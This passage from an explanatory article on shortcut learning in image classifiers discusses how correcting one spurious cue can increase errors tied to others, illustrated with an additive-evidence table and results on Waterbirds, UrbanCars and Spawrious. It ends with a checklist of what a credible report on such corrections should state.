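If the network changes its answer on 4,000 generated slides and the teacher detects a real change in the cells on 1,000 of them, the score is 25%. The score should approach 100% as the network stops responding to colour. This avoids the shortage of minority images, but if the generator is bad at changing colour, few of its images will expose the shortcut and the score will be too high.

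An owner can get somewhat more out of the existing images with cross-validation, which means training the model several times and holding back a different part of the data each time. All ten minority images then count towards the choice of settings. But an accuracy of 50% measured on ten images is still uncertain by about 31 points in either direction, so new minority images for validation help more than any refinement of the search for settings.

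### When the correction moves the problem

Each dataset in that comparison has one designated cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues report that when a dataset has several shortcuts, reducing a model's reliance on one increases its reliance on others. They found this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a smaller object correlate with the type of car.

Worst-group accuracy can rise even when a correction makes one of a model's weaknesses worse. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 71.2% and eliminated the accuracy drop caused by an unusual background, but it increased the drop caused by an unusual object to 16.4 points. The worst group contains images in which both the background and the object are unusual, and its large overall gain hid this increase.

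*Peel, Don't Whack* explains this with a model that adds up evidence. Suppose the car contributes 2 to the correct answer, the background 3 and the object 2.5, and a cue counts against the answer when it is unusual. The network is right if the total is above zero:

| Background | Object | Total before | Total after the network ignores the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 7.5 | 4.5 |
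| Unusual | Usual | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Usual | Unusual | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Unusual | Unusual | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The correction raises the lowest total from −3.5 to −0.5, but it also turns a correct answer into a wrong one in the group where only the object is unusual, because the usual background no longer outweighs the object. In general, removing a cue of strength *s* makes a group's answer wrong if the cue supports the right answer there and the group's total was above zero but no greater than *s*. The lowest total can only rise as the owner removes more cues, and every group is right once the car outweighs the remaining cues combined. In this example, removing the object as well would leave every total at 2.

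The weight on the object is 2.5 both before and after the correction. So a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the network relies more on the remaining cue, which is what the phrase "amplifies the reliance" suggests. An auditor can test whether reliance has increased by swapping the object in the same images before and after the correction and comparing how much the logit changes.

Experiments mostly support the additive account. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested it on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. When the network was trained to ignore the background, accuracy on images where only the watermark was unusual fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When it was trained to ignore the watermark instead, accuracy on images where only the background was unusual fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the first correction, to 85.8% after the second,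 and to 98.2% when the network learned to ignore both cues.

The harm was much larger with more cues. When pictures of cats and dogs had eight planted cues and the correction covered four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images whose only unusual cues were among the other four.

In a similar experiment with four cues, the account wrongly predicted no change for groups whose unusual cues were all covered; these groups lost 8.5 points. *MiMu* (2025), which introduces a method for correcting several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one, and says the effects of such interactions are still unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* is a preprint by one author, who discloses using AI tools for the proofs, experiments and text, so others need to check its theory.

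Remedies exist, but they depend on covering the right cues. Li and colleagues report that their Last Layer Ensemble method mitigates multiple shortcuts without strengthening others. *Peel, Don't Whack* trains on edited images and reached 94.1% accuracy in the worst group with exact edits for both UrbanCars cues, but 72.0% with edits from a generative model. Across the paper's experiments, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check had changed the type of background.

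Bad edits can also undo a correction. In the Waterbirds experiment that covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label. Anyone who corrects a model with generated images should therefore look through a random sample of those images.

Redundant cues are easy to miss in the final test too. With eight cues present, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in the logits found all eight cues. The auditor should also change several cues at once. *Inference Dynamics* does this on UrbanCars by replacing the background and removing the object in the same image.

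### Standard training as a competitor

With correct group labels, the five corrections raised average group accuracy in 42 of the 45 combinations of method and dataset that Delzer and Bender tested. But the five earlier benchmarks they cite, published between 2021 and 2024, often gave mixed results, and standard training sometimes did as well as the corrections or better.

The two findings may be compatible. In the April 2026 comparison, the cue was very strong, and the uncorrected networks had to be chosen by ordinary validation accuracy, which favours a network that uses the cue. Most of the corrections used group labels for both training and selection, so some of their advantage could come from the labels instead of the method. Balancing the data achieved most of the gain on Waterbirds, so a comparison should include standard training that uses the same labels.

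*Peel, Don't Whack* has examples of special methods that brought no benefit. These are worst-group accuracies on the two versions of Spawrious, the generated dog pictures:

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Group DRO | 80.1% | 40.2% |

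ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method, needs only class labels for its validation images. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which both learn from group labels, clearly improved on standard training in the one-to-one version.

The same method can also score very differently in two studies. Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on the celebrity portraits was 81.1% in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison but 49.8% in *Peel, Don't Whack*, which used one optimiser for all methods and always kept the last version of the network. On UrbanCars, *Peel, Don't Whack* reported the higher figure for Just Train Twice, 71.2% compared with 55.8% in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024). Results for standard training vary too, with a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' later comparison.

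A weak baseline can make a modest correction look impressive. Vitry and colleagues' correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 18 points to 63.8%, which is still below that 74.9%. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers rarely compare related methods, and that different assumptions about the available data make such comparisons difficult.

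### What a credible report states

Someone reading a claim that a correction worked should be able to find:

- the number of images in each group for training, validation and testing
- accuracy in every group before and after the correction, including groups where several cues are unusual at once, with margins of error
- how many settings the developers tried, and which images and score they used to choose between them
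- results from several training runs, with the spread between them
- the result of standard training with equally careful tuning and the same labels
- where the group labels came from, and how many were right when a person checked a sample from the minority groups
- how far the logits move when someone edits the cue, for the corrected cue and for others that the model might use instead
- accuracy on images from a source that played no part in training or correction, such as another hospital
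- whether the people who ran the comparison also developed one of the methods
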